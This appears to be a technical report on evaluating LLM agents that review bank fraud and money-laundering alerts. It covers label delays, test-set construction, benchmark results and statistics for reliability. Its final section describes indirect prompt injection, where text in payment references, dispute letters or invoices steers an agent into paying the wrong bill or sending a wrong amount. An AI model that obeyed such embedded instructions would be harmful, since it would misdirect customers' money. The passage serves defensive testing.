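Confirming fraud takes time. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in a real detection system. Operators had blocked only 1% of the compromised cards an hour after the first fraud on each card, and 30% after a day. Most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. Testers who took their labels one day after the payments would count about 70% of these cards as legitimate.

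Other confirmations take months. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait a "blind period" and notes that payment firms commonly allow 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model.

According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), delay only makes estimates out of date if the arrival of labels doesn't depend on the system's decision or on the true answer. When fraud labels arrive depends on both. Victims complain, but hardly anyone contacts the bank to confirm an ordinary purchase, so the bank treats a payment as harmless once enough time has passed without a dispute.

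A bank may never learn whether a payment was part of a money laundering scheme. *AMLgentex* (2025), which describes a generator of synthetic payment data, points out that a report to the authorities is not a confirmed crime and that banks rarely hear of a conviction promptly, if at all.

Past analysts' decisions also contain errors, so they are unreliable as correct answers for test cases. According to Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Issues a 15 Million Dollar Civil Penalty Against Shinhan Bank America* (2023), FinCEN found that the bank's analysts lacked the training and experience to reach well-supported decisions. They sometimes justified clearing an alert by whether the bank had filed an earlier report, without analyzing the account itself. A test that treats such decisions as correct penalizes an agent for escalating fraud the analyst missed and rewards it for repeating the analyst's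 mistake.

### How uninvestigated alerts hide missed fraud

Banks mostly investigate the alerts that someone has escalated, so they learn much less about the ones they closed. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which cases have known answers. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas and Boldea, 2025) describes it for claims, where only an investigation can establish fraud with high certainty.

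In the invented month of 10,000 alerts, the agent escalated 190 frauds and closed 10. Suppose investigators examine every escalated alert, customers report 2 of the 10 missed frauds, and nobody looks at the other closed alerts:

| | If the bank investigated every alert | With the answers it actually has |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts with a known answer | 10,000 | 2,152 |
| Frauds the agent escalated | 190 | 190 |
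| Frauds the agent closed | 10 | 2 |
| Miss rate | 10 of 200, or 5% | 2 of 192, or 1% |

The agent's true miss rate exceeds the bank's 3% limit, but its apparent rate is well below it. The gap would be even larger for a much worse agent. If an agent closed 50 of the 200 frauds and customers again reported one in five, its true miss rate would be 25%, but its apparent rate would be about 6%.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects this problem to verification bias in medicine. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive, they overestimate the share of disease that the first test catches, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. Statisticians have formulas to correct for this, but *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found that these formulas fail when the data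 contain few missed cases. The bank's data also contain few missed cases, so the bank has to investigate some of the alerts it closed.

### A procedure for building the test set

1. Freeze each case's records as they stood when the analyst or agent had to decide.
2. Split the cases by date, so that all the test cases are later than the cases used for development.
3. Investigate a random sample of closed alerts.
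4. Have two people label the hard cases independently, and let a third settle disagreements.
5. Add rare and costly types of fraud on purpose, then weight the results to match real work.

Freezing matters because a case file often contains facts the bank learned after the alert. If an alert dates from March 3 and an investigator changed the account's status to "closed for fraud" on March 20, an agent that reads today's database will see the answer. Filtering by transaction date doesn't solve this, because a refund for fraud may carry the date of the original payment. The bank needs to know when each record entered its systems, and it has to restore values that employees have since overwritten.

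The same applies to outside sources such as news and sanctions lists. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) warns that searches with a date filter can still return material from after the cutoff, because document dates are unreliable. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same risk in databases with imprecise timestamps. Programs can check for such leaks. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), which tests agents that build trading strategies, automatically fails any run that relied on information from after the decision date. For a fraud agent, a program could compare the entry time of every record in the trace with the time of the decision.

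Names can also give away the answer. In one FAA dataset, for example, merchant names contained the word "fraud". In *FraudBench*, Pai and Xian (2026) wrote cases in which callers try to defraud a bank's agent, then used an LLM to replace labels such as "acct_mule" with neutral ones.

Splitting cases into development and test sets by date prevents a less obvious leak. According to *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey, a model that does well on randomly split data can do much worse when the data is split by time. A fraud agent can be affected even if it never trained on the bank's cases, because its developers use them to adjust its instructions and thresholds. If a ring of money mules used 40 accounts and a random split put 30 of them in the development set, the developers could tune the agent to recognize that ring, and the 10 accounts in the test set would be too easy.

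Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, used days 0–41 of an online payment dataset to train a scorer, days 42–69 to set thresholds and days 70–181 for testing. A bank also has to leave time for the last labels to arrive. If it waits 120 days, a test on December 1 can include alerts only up to early August, and criminals may have changed their methods since then. Deng proves that a bank can't use old labels to guarantee the error rate of current decisions unless it assumes a limit on how fast that rate changes.

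For the random sample, the bank might investigate 785 of the month's 7,850 closed alerts, or one in 10. It would expect to find about one of the 10 missed frauds, and each fraud it found would count as 10. An estimate based on one fraud is very rough, so the bank will probably need several months of samples. It can also sample more heavily among alerts with high risk scores, as long as it records each alert's chance of selection. If it investigates one in 20 low-scoring alerts, each fraud it finds there counts as 20. The investigators should start from the records, not the old conclusion, which could influence them.

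Sampling too few or too many payments can add to investigators' work. In Deng's simulation with a three-day label delay, when people checked a sample of 5% of online payments, they had to review 27.0% in total because there was too little evidence to justify automating more. Checking 10% reduced the total to 23.2%, but checking 30% raised it to 37.6% because the checks themselves added so much work.

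Comparing labels from two people who work independently shows how clear the right answer is. For *AStockArena* (2026), an evaluation of trading agents, two annotators independently labeled the agents' decisions and agreed on 95.77% of labels, with a mean kappa of 0.814. Two outside practitioners then joined the review of disagreements. Money laundering can be harder to judge. In *RiskTagger* (2025), which describes an agent that labels cryptocurrency accounts, experts settled the reference labels by majority vote because the judgments are subjective. The agent matched those labels on 95 of 113 accounts (84.1%), but 78 of the matches were accounts with low or no risk. Testers should keep the individual votes and report disputed cases separately, because an agent that disagrees with the majority on those cases may be no more wrong than the experts who were outvoted.

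It also helps to ask labelers both whether the alert was really fraud and what a careful analyst should have decided from the frozen records. These answers can differ, because a scam payment might look entirely normal at the time. Closing that alert still counts as a missed fraud, but testers shouldn't expect a better prompt to fix it. Labelers also need the option "can't tell", because otherwise their guesses would be recorded as official answers.

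Testers need to select rare cases deliberately because a random sample contains few of them. In the invented month, 1,000 random alerts would contain about 20 frauds, including one account takeover. Pai and Xian instead wrote nine cases for each of ten fraud types. A balanced set like this can reveal an agent's weakness on one type, but the overall result needs to be weighted by each type's share of real fraud. Suppose an agent misses 30% of 100 takeovers and 1% of 100 other frauds. The raw miss rate is 15.5%, but if takeovers make up only 5% of real frauds, the expected rate in use is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 2.5%.

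The bank should also calculate a result weighted by money, because a miss rate based on the number of payments can understate or overstate losses. Among the payments that Deng's method approved automatically in one card dataset, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the payments. In a cryptocurrency dataset, fraud's share of the money was only about 4% of its share of the payments.

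### Past cases, synthetic cases and replayed incidents

Past cases are the best basis for estimating how the agent will perform on the bank's ordinary work. They contain the bank's own customers, messy records and unfinished investigations, and a model is unlikely to have seen them in training. Their weakness is that some answers are missing or wrong, which the bank can fix only by paying people to investigate.

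Designers of synthetic cases know the correct answer to each one and can create as many rare frauds as they like. They can also change one fact to see whether the decision changes. Some of Pai and Xian's cases meet every condition for approval except one, such as a request to raise a cash withdrawal limit to $10 above the maximum.

However, synthetic criminals behave the way their designers imagine real ones do. In *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), the same author built both the simulator and the detector, and the paper acknowledges that the simulated crimes may be easier to separate from normal payments than real crimes are. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) also cautions that synthetic data can't capture every detail of a real investigation.

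Simulating human review also requires assumptions. *PixSim* (2026), which simulates fraud in instant payments, assumes that analysts stop 85% of the account takeovers they review but only 55% of the frauds that rely on manipulating the victim. It also assumes a median review time of six minutes, for which there was no public source.

Synthetic data are more convincing for testing the evaluation method itself. In the *KONTOGRAPH* simulation, only 14.5% of criminal payments receive a confirmed label, and evasive crimes receive one about half as often as standard ones. *AMLgentex* can deliberately mislabel innocent accounts connected to launderers. The true labels are known in both cases, so a bank could use such data to measure how much error missing or false labels cause in its own scoring method.

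Replayed incidents combine real criminal behavior with answers that investigators have worked out in detail. But well-known incidents are the most likely to appear in a model's training text, and a model that has read where stolen money went may seem to trace it skillfully. To check for this, testers can hide names and dates and compare the results with those from the original version, an approach that *Agentic Trading* describes for trading agents. They can also choose incidents from after the model's training cutoff, but the vendor's stated date is only a rough guide. *FINCOSMOS* cites evidence that a model's knowledge can effectively end months earlier.

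A bank will probably need all of these, scored separately, because an average wouldn't show how well the agent does on any one of them. It could use past cases to estimate the miss rate, synthetic cases to test the agent on rare frauds and permission limits, and its own unpublished incidents to test it on long investigations.

### AMLBench: tracing money in real incidents

*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed public test on real incidents. It turns 24 cryptocurrency incidents from 2018 to 2025 into tracing tasks. The data contain 5.05 million transfers on Ethereum, a public blockchain, with between 32 and 2.62 million transfers per case.

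The agent starts with an average of 14 known transfers, a case identifier and a time window. It has eight tools for looking up transfers and accounts and for spotting swaps, splits and other movements of funds. It decides which accounts to follow and when to stop, then submits the transfers it considers part of the case. A program compares the submitted transfers with the labels.

Fu and colleagues ran their agent on GPT-6 Astra once per case, with at most 50 rounds of tool calls. Precision averaged 80.8% and recall 59.7%, with every case counting equally. The individual results vary enormously:

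| Case | Relevant transfers | Share the agent saw | Transfers submitted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upbit | 431,719 | 0.6% | 1,800 | 85.2% | 0.4% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2.2% | 2,085 | 94.2% | 1.0% |
| PlusToken | 48,074 | 2.5% | 903 | 100% | 1.9% |
| ATO | 51 | 100% | 333 | 15.3% | 100% |
| Bitpoint | 52 | 100% | 648 | 7.6% | 94.2% |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 100% | 6 | 16.7% | 0.5% |
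| Lendf.Me | 529 | 100% | 338 | 99.4% | 63.5% |

The agent found an average of 59.7% of the relevant transfers per case, but the three largest cases contain 98% of all relevant transfers. Across all cases combined, it found only about 12,000 of 691,539, or 1.7%. Across the other 21 cases combined, it found about 62%. A bank whose investigations resemble the Bybit case would therefore learn little from the per-case average.

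The test's design explains part of the low recall in the largest cases, since an agent can hardly examine hundreds of thousands of transfers in 50 rounds. But the agent stopped working on Upbit after 34 rounds. It also recovered fewer than 3% of the relevant addresses in each of these cases, so the low recall probably didn't come only from skipping repeated transfers between the main accounts.

In the smaller cases, the agent had trouble selecting which transfers to submit. In ATO, it submitted 333 of the case's 334 transfers, so its perfect recall took almost no judgment. In BadgerDAO, it saw every relevant transfer but submitted only six transfers, one of which was correct. Recording both what the agent saw and what it submitted lets testers tell whether it failed to find the relevant transfers or found them but failed to select them.

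A comparison of four models on the Bybit case makes the same point. These are averages over as many as three runs per model:

| Model | Precision | Share of relevant transfers seen | Share of those kept in the submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6% | 1.95% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 2.19% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.0% | 1.82% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87.4% | 0.89% | 3.7% |

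Sol's precision is slightly higher than Astra's, but Sol submitted only about 200 of the relevant transfers it had seen, while Astra submitted roughly 2,000. An investigator who received Sol's report would have little reason to suspect that Sol had left out so much evidence it had seen.

The precision figures are accurate only if the labels are complete, because the program counts every unlabeled transfer as an error. The labels come from two earlier studies, both co-written by Fu, that traced funds from public reports and known addresses. If that tracing stopped too early, the agent would lose points for tracing further. In the Bitpoint case, 599 of the 648 submitted transfers had no label. If 300 of them belonged to the case, precision would be 54% instead of 7.6%. Experts could estimate the true figure by investigating a random sample of the 599.

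Labels can also include too much. In the Lendf.Me case, the agent saw but left out 193 transfers labeled relevant, 192 of which had an amount of zero. If the labels had excluded those 192, its recall would have been 99.7% instead of 63.5%. Testers should decide before scoring whether zero-value transfers belong in the answer, which depends on what the investigator needs.

Running each case only once adds more uncertainty. Fu and colleagues repeated a few small cases, including SpankChain. Two Astra runs on it found the same 30 relevant transfers, but one also submitted 18 unlabeled transfers that the other did not, which lowered its precision to 57%, compared with 86% for the other run. The average over 24 cases should be steadier, but a single case's score could easily change on a second attempt.

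The incidents are also public, and the prompt includes the case identifier and dates. A model that remembered a thief's address would know where to look, although its instructions still require it to find each transfer in the data before submitting it. The paper doesn't compare these results with a test that hides the identifying details. The agent can also see transfers from the whole period, more than six years for Upbit, whereas an investigator called in a week after a theft would see only one week of transfers.

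The benchmark is most relevant to a bank tracing funds after it has confirmed a crime. Every case starts with known suspicious transfers, so the results don't show how often the agent would clear a guilty customer or accuse an innocent one.

### What published evaluations leave out

Even a realistic test set can leave important questions unanswered if testers measure only accuracy. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, listed eight benchmarks relevant to LLMs in finance and judged that only one considered risk. Most of the others measured accuracy or investment returns.

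Gabani's July 2026 survey found a similar gap in research on fraud. None of its 18 works on fraud and investigation clearly reported the time per decision, the dollar cost per decision, or calibration (how well a system's stated probabilities match what happens). One gave the running time for a batch of cases, one gave token counts, and three included evidence from human reviewers or users. Four of the 14 works on content moderation gave some evidence on efficiency or cost.

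Under the strict criteria, the token counts in the FAA study didn't qualify as a cost, but a reader can convert them to dollars. The system used an average of 205,000 input tokens per alert, which at an assumed price of $2 per million tokens comes to $0.41 per alert, or $4,100 for 10,000 alerts. The average AMLBench case used 1.73 million tokens, or about $3.50 at the same price, and the Bybit run would have cost about $14. A bank that estimated its costs from short cases could greatly underestimate them.

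Gabani proposes five questions as the minimum evidence for putting such a system to use. The answers here are for the bank's invented fraud agent:

| Question | What the bank might record |
|---|---|
| How fast must the whole process be, and what share of cases will use the LLM? | Every alert uses it, and 95% must finish within 30 minutes |
| What does each decision cost at the expected volume, and is the benefit worth it? | $0.41 in input tokens, plus output tokens and investigators' time, compared with the cost of manual review |
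| What does the output trigger automatically, and what goes to a person? | The agent may close alerts scored below 0.60 and must hand over the rest |
| Does evidence support the explanations, and can tests detect invented ones? | The share of case files with unsupported statements, and the share of such files that the checks catch |
| What happens when someone attacks the system? | Results of tests with hidden instructions and manipulated records |

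Calibration belongs with the third question, because a threshold is only as reliable as the probabilities it is based on. The checklist doesn't fully cover the effect on people, so Gabani recommends separately reporting reviewers' accuracy, workload and overreliance on the system. The checklist also has no passing scores, so a bank could answer all five questions even if its results were poor.

The survey has limits. Gabani classified the works alone, so it is unknown whether a second reader would have agreed. The counts stop in May 2026, and a check in July found newer papers that reported calibration or a time limit. Gabani also searched specifically for production systems in content moderation but not for speed and cost in fraud detection, which may explain part of the difference between the two fields. The survey covers only public work, much of it from universities and on telephone fraud,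 and banks may well have measured the speed and cost of their own agents without publishing the results.

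## Choosing how many cases and repeated runs to test

In the invented month of 10,000 alerts, the agent missed 10 of 200 frauds, or 5%. A different 200 frauds would probably give a somewhat different rate, because chance affects which frauds end up in the test. A 95% confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, and intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 tests. Here the interval is about 2.7% to 9.0%, so the agent's true miss rate is probably above the bank's 3% limit but could be slightly below it.

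This calculation uses the Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses the same interval for agent runs. A simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when errors are rare. If the agent misses nothing in the test, this formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the agent will never miss anything.

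### How much fraud a test needs

If the agent's true miss rate were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of catching all 300 frauds in a test. A perfect result on 300 frauds therefore supports only a miss rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. More generally, no misses in n frauds supports a rate below about 3/n at the same confidence. If 2% of alerts are fraudulent, the bank would need about 15,000 unselected alerts to find 300 frauds, which is six weeks of its work.

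To show with 95% confidence that the agent's miss rate is below 3%, the bank needs to test it on 99 fraud cases with no misses, 157 with one or 208 with two. The bank has to choose the number of cases in advance, because if it keeps adding cases after each miss and stops at the first pass, a bad agent has many chances to pass by luck.

A good agent can also fail the test if there are too few cases. Limiting the agent to low-scoring alerts reduced its misses to 4 of 200 frauds, or 2%, but the confidence interval still runs from 0.8% to 5.0%. If the true miss rate is 2%, the bank needs about 1,600 frauds, or eight months of alerts, for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 3%. A bank that can't wait that long has to find fraud cases more efficiently, use a better agent or accept a limit above 3%.

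### Finding more fraud with fewer investigations

Investigating a larger share of the high-scoring alerts, as described earlier, also finds fraud faster. In this invented example, the bank divides 15,000 alerts by risk score:

| | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Share investigated | All | One in four |
| Frauds found | 240 | 15 |
| Frauds the agent missed | 6 | 3 |
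| Weight of each fraud | 1 | 4 |

Investigating these 6,000 cases reveals 255 frauds, compared with about 120 if the cases had been chosen at random. But the sample now contains too many high-scoring frauds, which are easier to catch, so the raw miss rate of 9 in 255, or 3.5%, is too low. Counting each lower-scoring fraud four times corrects for this and gives a miss rate of (6 + 3 × 4) / (240 + 15 × 4), or 6%.

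Weighting corrects the estimate but makes it less certain. If the agent had missed two of the 15 low-scoring frauds instead of three, the estimate would be 4.7%, and with four misses it would be 7.3%. An interval calculated as if the bank had seen 18 misses in 300 separate frauds would be too narrow.

Precision needs weights too, because extra fraud in the test set inflates it, as in the FAA test.

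### Running the same case several times

An LLM usually chooses its words partly at random, so an agent can catch a fraud in one run and close the same alert in the next. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured how often this kind of thing happens. They gave 18 models 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Code compared the final records with the correct ones. These are the results for four of the models:

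| Model | Average success | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Passed in some | Passed in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

If each task were run only once, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 would look about equally good. But the number of tasks that GPT-6 Astra passed in every run was more than three times Kimi-K3's. Some of the variation between runs came from the simulated customers, who worded their replies differently each time.

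The usual measure of repeated success is pass^k, the chance that k runs of the same case all succeed. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 8 successes in 10 runs, 70 of the 210 possible groups of four contain only successes, so pass^4 is 33%. Simply calculating 0.8⁴ gives 41%, and Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this shortcut is too high on average.

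Testers should calculate pass^k for each case and then average the results. An agent that always solves 80 of 100 cases and never solves the others has a pass^4 of 80%. An agent that solves each case 80% of the time has a pass^4 of 41%, although both succeed in 80% of runs.

A bank normally runs its agent once per alert, but criminals repeat their methods. If the agent catches a type of fraud 90% of the time and a thief tries it ten times, the chance of catching all ten attempts is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, assuming the runs are independent.

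In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such inconsistency in agents that operate ordinary desktop software. One agent, running on GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten.

Removing the randomness in word choice raised pass^3 for two small models but lowered it for a third, from 22.2% to 16.6%. Clearer instructions helped all three of the larger models tested, and pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers used the grading code to write those instructions, so the gains may be larger than a bank could expect. Even so, checking the instructions is an easy first step when results vary. An agent told to "escalate unusual payments" might look for payments unusual for this customer in one run and unusual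 for customers in general in the next.

### Why repeats don't replace new cases

Running one case 20 times shows a lot about how the agent handles that case but almost nothing about how it handles other frauds. Testers may still be tempted to run 20 cases 20 times each and report 400 results, because another run costs perhaps $0.41 in input tokens, by the earlier estimate, while a new case takes an investigator's time.

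Milletarì and Kundu separate the two sources of uncertainty. With M independently chosen cases and N runs of each,

variance of the average = τ²/M + q/(M × N)

where τ² measures how much the true success rate differs between cases, and q is the average variance between runs of the same case. More runs shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, the average success rate was 48%, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which made the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

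For a fraud agent that catches 95% of frauds, suppose 80% of the variance is between cases. The bank can then compare three designs:

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 frauds, one run each | 200 | 1.5 points |
| 200 frauds, five runs each | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 frauds, one run each | 1,000 | 0.7 points |

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found a similar pattern in programming tests. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the intervals by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. It recommends a pilot with two or three runs per task to see how much the outcomes vary.

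To calculate a valid confidence interval, testers can average the runs of each case and treat each average as one result. Or they can use a bootstrap, in which a program draws cases at random thousands of times, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. The program has to keep all runs of a case together, as Li and colleagues did.

Related cases should also be grouped when calculating uncertainty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that its author's first interval was too narrow because he had treated 370 tasks from 46 code repositories as independent. In a fraud test, all the accounts from one ring of money mules should form a single group.

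A sensible plan for the bank is to test the agent once on as many different frauds as it can, then run perhaps 100 of them ten times each. It can estimate the miss rate from the large set and consistency from the small one.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

When the bank changes the agent's model or instructions, it should test both versions on the same cases. Suppose it runs each version on 300 frauds:

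| | New version catches | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 278 | 2 |
| Old version misses | 12 | 8 |

The old version misses 20 frauds (6.7%) and the new one misses 10 (3.3%). The new version is very likely better, even though the separate intervals for the two rates, 4.4% to 10.1% and 1.8% to 6.0%, overlap. The versions differ on only 14 frauds, and the new one does better on 12 of them. If they were equally good, each of the 14 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

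This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use an approximate form for repeated runs, counting a task as solved only if every run succeeds. They also apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the number of successes per task, which can detect an improvement from one successful run in three to two in three.

Testers should review the two frauds that only the new version missed, since an overall improvement can come with new weaknesses. Milletarì and Kundu analyzed one of the models from Li and colleagues before and after extra training. Its average success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, but its results improved on 291 tasks and got worse on 126. Many of these changes were small enough to be due to chance, so testers should repeat a case before concluding that the new version does worse on it.

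It also helps to run the old version twice. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), an unchanged coding agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in another, on the same tasks. If a new version had gained six runs, the improvement would have been no larger than this ordinary variation.

### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a broader set of measures, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They first released the work in February 2026 and later added newer models. They score each of four dimensions from 0 to 1:

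| Dimension | What the testers do | How they score it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times | Average of how well the outcomes, the steps taken and the costs agree |
| Robustness | Cause tool faults, change data formats and reword instructions | Accuracy under each change divided by normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Ask the agent after each task how likely it is to have succeeded | 1 minus the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0) |
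| Safety | Have an LLM judge look for broken rules | 1 minus the chance of a violation times its average severity |

A task's outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Out of five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is kept separate because an average could hide a rare disaster.

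The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks were 165 general research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service cases from τ-bench. They dropped 24 other airline cases because earlier work had found errors in them.

On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents range from 17% to 80% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while reliability improved moderately on the airline cases and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

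The tracker reports how often an agent gives a higher probability of success to a task it solved than to one it failed, where 0.5 is chance. Scores range from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent scores 0.54, so its stated confidence would be nearly useless for choosing which alerts are uncertain enough to hand over.

Agents kept 81% to 100% of their accuracy when tools failed, but about 90% of the injected faults were timeouts, server errors and other failures with a clear error message. The earlier fault-injection studies found that agents do much worse when a tool silently returns bad data, so these high scores are limited evidence of robustness.

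Reliability may have lagged less than the comparison suggests, for three reasons. Robustness was already close to 1 for many models, so it had little room to rise. The consistency formula can give an agent a lower score after it improves. For example, an agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time falls from 1 to 0 on that task. Finally, there were only 26 airline cases, so the estimates are imprecise. An agent that solved 21 of them would have a confidence interval from 62% to 91% for its success rate.

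Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *New Paper* that their choice of measures is partly subjective and that reliability could matter less once agents are accurate enough. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they put that point at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy.

Their results don't include the newest models, some of which seem much more consistent. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had the same outcome in all 20 runs on 378 of 507 tasks, compared with 173 for GPT-5.4. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test on difficult programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 9. But Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 would be the better choice for someone who can check several attempts and keep the best one, but a fraud agent that closes alerts on its own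 gets only one attempt.

### Agents that are consistently wrong

Consistency is worthless if the agent is consistently wrong. The least accurate agent on the Princeton tracker succeeds 17% of the time but scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, higher than three agents with accuracy above 60%. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analytical decisions, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all 18 tasks of one type in all three attempts.

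Rabanser and colleagues reply that, at the same accuracy, it is better for an agent to fail on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks than on a different set each time. Developers can then study those failures and add safeguards. For example, a bank that knew its agent always missed investment scams could have an investigator review every alert that showed signs of one.

That works only if the bank finds the weakness before criminals do. The scam victim discussed earlier sent eight transfers of $640. An agent that independently catches each such transfer half the time would miss all eight only 0.4% of the time, while an agent that never recognizes this kind of scam would always miss all eight. Until someone fixes the weakness, the inconsistent agent protects this customer better.

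A consistency score therefore shouldn't count toward approval on its own. Pass^k is safer, because an agent that always fails scores zero. The bank should also list which frauds the agent caught in every run, in some runs and in none. Investigators can look for a shared pattern among the frauds it never caught. For frauds it caught only sometimes, the agent may need clearer instructions or an extra check.

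### Testing fraud types and customer groups

Results can differ greatly from one kind of case to another, so an overall average may not reflect performance on any one kind. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 32% overall on the tasks set by Li and colleagues, but it passed 68.6% of the retail tasks and only 8.3% of the car insurance tasks.

The invented bank allows the agent to miss at most 10% of any one type of fraud. To show this for account takeovers with 95% confidence, the bank needs at least 29 takeovers with no misses. A typical month has about ten, so collecting an ordinary sample would take three months, and one miss would raise the requirement to 46. In the earlier example, the agent missed 3 of 10 takeovers. The interval for its miss rate runs from 11% to 60%, all above the limit, so even this small sample is enough to fail the agent.

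Comparing two customer groups takes more cases. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The result depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| Difference between the groups | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| The agent escalates 20% or 40% of harmless alerts | About 80 harmless alerts |
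| The agent escalates 20% or 25% of harmless alerts | About 1,100 harmless alerts |
| The agent misses 5% or 15% of frauds | About 140 frauds |
| The agent misses 3% or 6% of frauds | About 750 frauds |

Harmless alerts are plentiful, so most banks could tell fairly quickly whether the agent escalates one group's harmless alerts twice as often. Missed fraud is much harder to compare because, at 2% prevalence, getting 750 frauds per group takes 37,500 alerts from each. For a small group, the bank may have to combine several quarters or add realistic test cases. If it still has too few frauds, it should report the interval and say that it can't rule out a large difference. Reporting "no significant difference" from 30 frauds in each group would be misleading.

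Small samples can also suggest differences that don't exist. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) tested a customer-support agent on simulated customers with different personalities. On one task, the agent's success rate was 50% with some personalities and 100% with others. Personality may well matter, but the experiment had only 19 simulations across five tasks, so one or two different outcomes could have changed the result.

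The more groups a bank compares, the more likely it is to find a difference that is only due to chance. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% threshold is 64%. The bank should therefore decide in advance which groups and fraud types to compare, and test any surprising result again on new cases.

The earlier test, which changes only the customer's name, needs fewer cases. A few hundred pairs can reveal a fairly small effect, and testers can analyze them the same way they compare two versions of the agent. But this test can miss unfair treatment that doesn't depend on the name. For example, an agent that ignores names might still treat regular transfers abroad as suspicious, and so escalate more harmless alerts from immigrants. Testers would have to compare real cases from both groups to find that.

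## Testing with deceptive text and changing fraud

The tests described so far use fixed cases, but fraudsters can change what they write and how they steal once they learn what gets past the agent. A bank therefore also has to test the agent against people trying to fool it.

### Text written by the people under investigation

A fraud agent has to read text from suspects because much of the evidence on an alert comes from them. Payers type the references on their transfers, customers write emails and dispute letters and attach invoices, and merchants choose the names that appear on card statements. Even a stranger can add text to someone's records by sending them one dollar with a message. Gabani notes that ordinary case records can contain text that an attacker controls. He also finds that published work on LLMs in fraud usually includes no adversarial testing.

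Some of this text is false evidence. In the earlier mule case, for example, a real mule could have sent the same message about a group trip and attached a forged invoice from the travel company.

Other text contains instructions addressed to the agent, an attack called indirect prompt injection. An LLM receives its instructions and its evidence as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction in the evidence. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives two banking examples. In one, injected text makes the agent pay a bill when the user had asked for a transfer to savings. In the other, the user asks the agent to send a colleague half the cost of a dinner, but a false correction in the records changes the total, so the agent makes the requested transfer with the wrong amount.

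The second example is close to false evidence, and it needs a different remedy from the first. An agent should ignore any instruction in a dispute letter, but it can't ignore every invoice, because innocent customers send them too. It has to check the invoices or hand the case over.

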